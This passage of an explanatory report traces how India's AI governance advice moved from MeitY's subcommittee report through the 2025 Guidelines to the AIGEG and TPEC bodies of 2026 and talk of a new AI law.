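- voluntary commitments from companies on transparency;
- a study of technical measures against AI risks;
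- a sub-group to work with MeitY on measures for the proposed Digital India Act, including better handling of complaints.

The first two matter most because the secretariat would carry out the next three. The subcommittee thought regulators and departments were dealing with AI harms piecemeal. It accepted that specialised sectors need some piecemeal handling but wanted a more holistic approach, according to a law firm's summary on Creative First.

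The committee would meet regularly to align existing efforts, issue joint guidance, strengthen laws and promote self-regulation. It would also look for risks in AI systems from private companies that no regulator currently deals with. Its members would be officials, regulators and outside experts from industry and academia. The subcommittee wanted it to be an "empowered mechanism", but the committee's tasks are those of a coordinator, and none would obviously let it overrule a ministry.

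Under the proposal, an inter-ministerial body would have made policy decisions and MeitY would have handled the daily work. This would have made permanent the division of roles under which the subcommittee had worked.

This would have given MeitY more influence than the word "secretariat" suggests. The subcommittee argued that the risk of harm "has to be real and specific" before regulation is worth discussing, and the secretariat would run the database that recorded such harm. MeitY, which favoured a light touch, would therefore have controlled much of the evidence for regulating. But MeitY had the technical staff, and the PSA's office had no obvious source of incident reports.

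### The consultation and its two totals

MeitY first set a deadline of 27 January 2025 for comments. It must have extended the deadline, since IndiaAI gives 27 February as the closing date. Storyboard18 still gave the January date in its report on a parliamentary reply of 19 March.

In that reply, Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the consultation was complete and had drawn "more than 100 suggestions". By November, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, more than 2,500 submissions had come from government bodies, academic institutions, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals.

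Late responses are unlikely to explain the difference, because the consultation had been closed for 20 days when Prasada spoke. "More than 100" is true of 2,500, but a minister with 2,500 responses would have had good reason to give the larger figure.

The two figures may count different things. The Centre for Internet & Society wrote that it had followed the submission guidelines by organising its comments under the report's headings and text. If others did the same, MeitY could have counted about 100 respondents in March and their individual comments in November, an average of roughly 25 each. The wording doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because "suggestions" sounds like individual comments and "submissions" sounds like whole responses. Prasada may also have been using an early, partial count. The figures can't be reconciled with any confidence, and 2,500 isn't a reliable count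 of the people and organisations that took part.

### Objections to the report

The Centre for Internet & Society welcomed the report and hoped for more opportunities to comment. One of its reservations was that the report didn't define AI, although it acknowledged that the subcommittee had explained why. Asked about liability in March, Prasada gave the official defence that AI is changing quickly, so any definition should stay adaptable. The Guidelines nevertheless include the OECD's definition of an AI system in their glossary. Because the Guidelines are non-binding, that definition doesn't decide which companies a law would cover.

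Civil society's place in the proposed bodies is a harder problem. The coordination committee's outside members were to come from industry and academia and bring in the views of users as well as developers. In the foreword to the Guidelines, Krishnan promised "consistent dialogue" with civil society, among others. The only specific job the drafting committee gave civil society was to watch companies and report violations, as the companies' competitors were also meant to do. Organisations can do this without being asked, and it gives them no say in the rules.

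TRAI had wanted an independent statutory authority, but the subcommittee put its secretariat inside MeitY, the ministry that funds and promotes the AI industry. The drafting committee described MeitY's roles as promoting the adoption of AI "while providing regulatory guidance", and did not treat them as a conflict.

The closest thing to an official answer is that regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India keep their enforcement powers in their own sectors. This works reasonably well for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, but less well for a company that no sectoral regulator oversees. The subcommittee wanted its coordination committee to fill this gap, among others.

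### The drafting committee of July 2025

In July 2025 MeitY formed a new committee to review the comments and write the final text. Ravindran, who had chaired the subcommittee, also chaired the new committee. Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma joined it too, so all three publicly known members of the subcommittee helped decide how to handle criticism of their own report.

The Guidelines list eleven people:

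- five from MeitY or its IndiaAI unit: Abhishek Singh, Kavita Bhatia, Abhishek Aggarwal, Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan and Kalika Bali, an adviser on Safe and Trusted AI;
- two from other government bodies: Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Avinash Agarwal of the Department of Telecommunications;
- four from outside government: Ravindran, Sharma, the lawyer Rahul Matthan and the policy researcher Amlan Mohanty.

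Nobody on the list represents the PSA's office. The drafting committee was MeitY's own, and the ministry's people were the largest bloc on it.

The drafting committee also relied on its members' earlier work. The Guidelines' references include a forthcoming paper on AI incident reporting that Ravindran co-wrote, another on the same subject by Agarwal and a colleague, two papers by Mohanty, a blog post by Matthan and a set of frequently asked questions from Sharma's organisation, iSPIRT. Governments choose experts for what they have written, so this isn't improper, but it means that the Guidelines' agreement with Mohanty and Sahu, for example, isn't independent confirmation of their views.

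### What the Guidelines kept and what they changed

MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025, ten months after the subcommittee report. Despite the title, much of the document consists of recommendations to the government, and the practical guidance for companies and regulators takes up two pages.

The drafting committee kept most of the subcommittee's programme, including the whole-of-government approach, the incident database, voluntary commitments and technical measures. It added detail to some of these. The incident database, for instance, would be a national system that draws on local databases run by regulators or other authorised bodies, and organisations could report their own incidents without the threat of penalties.

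The biggest institutional change was to the coordinating body. The drafting committee renamed it the AI Governance Group and suggested the PSA as chair, with members from ministries, regulators and government advisory bodies. The subcommittee's version would have included outside experts. The drafting committee moved them to a separate Technology & Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), which MeitY would set up to advise the group, so they would no longer take part in the meetings where the government made decisions.

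TPEC took over part of the Technical Secretariat's role, and much of the rest went to the AI Safety Institute, a body under the IndiaAI Mission. The drafting committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards and assess risks.

The drafting committee also replaced the subcommittee's seven principles with seven "sutras", adapted from an August 2025 report by a Reserve Bank of India committee. One, "Innovation over Restraint", holds that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all other things being equal. The subcommittee had concluded that reducing harm should be the core principle of regulation, and it had defended innovation on the same grounds, since people may be unable to innovate when the law is unclear. The Guidelines prioritise innovation without this justification. The two positions would often lead to the same policy, but they differ when the evidence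 of harm is uncertain, which is common with new technology.

The drafting committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given "the current assessment of risks". It preferred enforcing existing laws and amending them where needed, and left new laws for the long term. It also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. MeitY's short-lived advisory of 1 March 2024 had come close to requiring such approval.

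The Guidelines' action plan asks the government to "conduct regulatory gap analysis" in the short term and to suggest legal amendments. The gap analysis was the subcommittee's original task, so the request is awkward after two years of work. IndiaAI says the subcommittee did carry out a gap analysis, so the drafting committee may have wanted a more detailed, sector-by-sector study.

### The two bodies of April 2026

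On 13 April 2026, five months after the Guidelines came out, MeitY issued two orders. One created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). The other, *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), created the expert committee to advise the AIGEG.

AIGEG differs considerably from the group in the Guidelines, whose authors had described their list of members as illustrative:

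| | AI Governance Group, as proposed in 2025 | AIGEG, as created in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | PSA | Minister for Electronics and IT |
| Vice-chair | none suggested | Minister of state for Electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science & Technology, Telecommunications | MeitY, Economic Affairs, Science & Technology, Telecommunications |
| Regulators | TRAI, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board, and sectoral bodies such as the Reserve Bank | none |
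| Advisers and others | NITI Aayog, the PSA's office | NITI Aayog, the PSA, the Chief Economic Adviser, the National Security Council Secretariat |

The PSA had been suggested as chair but became an ordinary member. MeitY's minister chairs the group, its junior minister is vice-chair and its secretary is convenor, so the ministry holds three of the ten seats and all the leading positions.

There is a reasonable case for this change, since a cabinet minister can take a proposal directly to the Cabinet, and the group includes the National Security Council Secretariat, one of the two coordinators that Mohanty and Sahu preferred to the PSA. But the change gives up the PSA's main advantage, which was having no stake in disputes about who should regulate AI.

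The absence of regulators is harder to defend, since MeitY tasked the group with coordinating policy across "ministries, departments and sectoral regulators". Leaving them out does keep the group small, as the drafting committee had wanted. The committee's own list would have made a group of about fifteen.

The word "Economic" in the group's name reflects a second mandate, which concerns jobs. Six of the group's nine terms of reference come almost word for word from the Guidelines. The other three cover a ten-year roadmap for introducing AI, a classification of AI uses as "deploy", "pilot" or "defer", and plans to soften the effects on workers. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* traces the jobs mandate to the government's Economic Survey, which had called for a coordinating authority to match the spread of AI to labour market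 conditions.

TPEC has six seats. MeitY's secretary chairs it, and the other members are Ravindran, Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar and one representative each from NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) and MAIT, the hardware manufacturers' association. Industry has half the seats, and NASSCOM founded DSCI. The drafting committee had wanted experts in law, public administration and national security as well as technology, but no seat is reserved for a lawyer, a security specialist or civil society.

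MeitY's secretary also convenes AIGEG, so the same official leads the experts and organises the meetings of the group they advise. This makes TPEC more like the Technical Secretariat described in the subcommittee's report than an independent panel. Ravindran chaired the subcommittee and the drafting committee and is an ordinary member of TPEC. He is the only person named in the records of all three bodies.

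### From guidelines towards a law

There is little public evidence of what either body has done. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* noted that TPEC had not yet announced its first meetings or priorities, and there seem to be no later reports of either body meeting. They may have met privately, as the subcommittee did for more than a year.

Two weeks after the orders, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that unnamed senior officials expected AIGEG to push for a single legal framework for AI companies. It would apply to every company offering AI services in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. Such a framework would go well beyond the Guidelines. The officials also expected AIGEG to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results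 within 12 to 18 months.

On 8 October 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with a focus on AI safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

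This call for a new law reversed Vaishnaw's April 2023 reply to Parliament. It departed less from the Guidelines, because the drafting committee had based its advice on the risks as they stood in 2025. But the committee had put new laws in the last stage of its action plan, and the minister called for one less than a year later.

The paper missed its deadline. On 6 December MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). It is unclear whether AIGEG or TPEC helped draft it.
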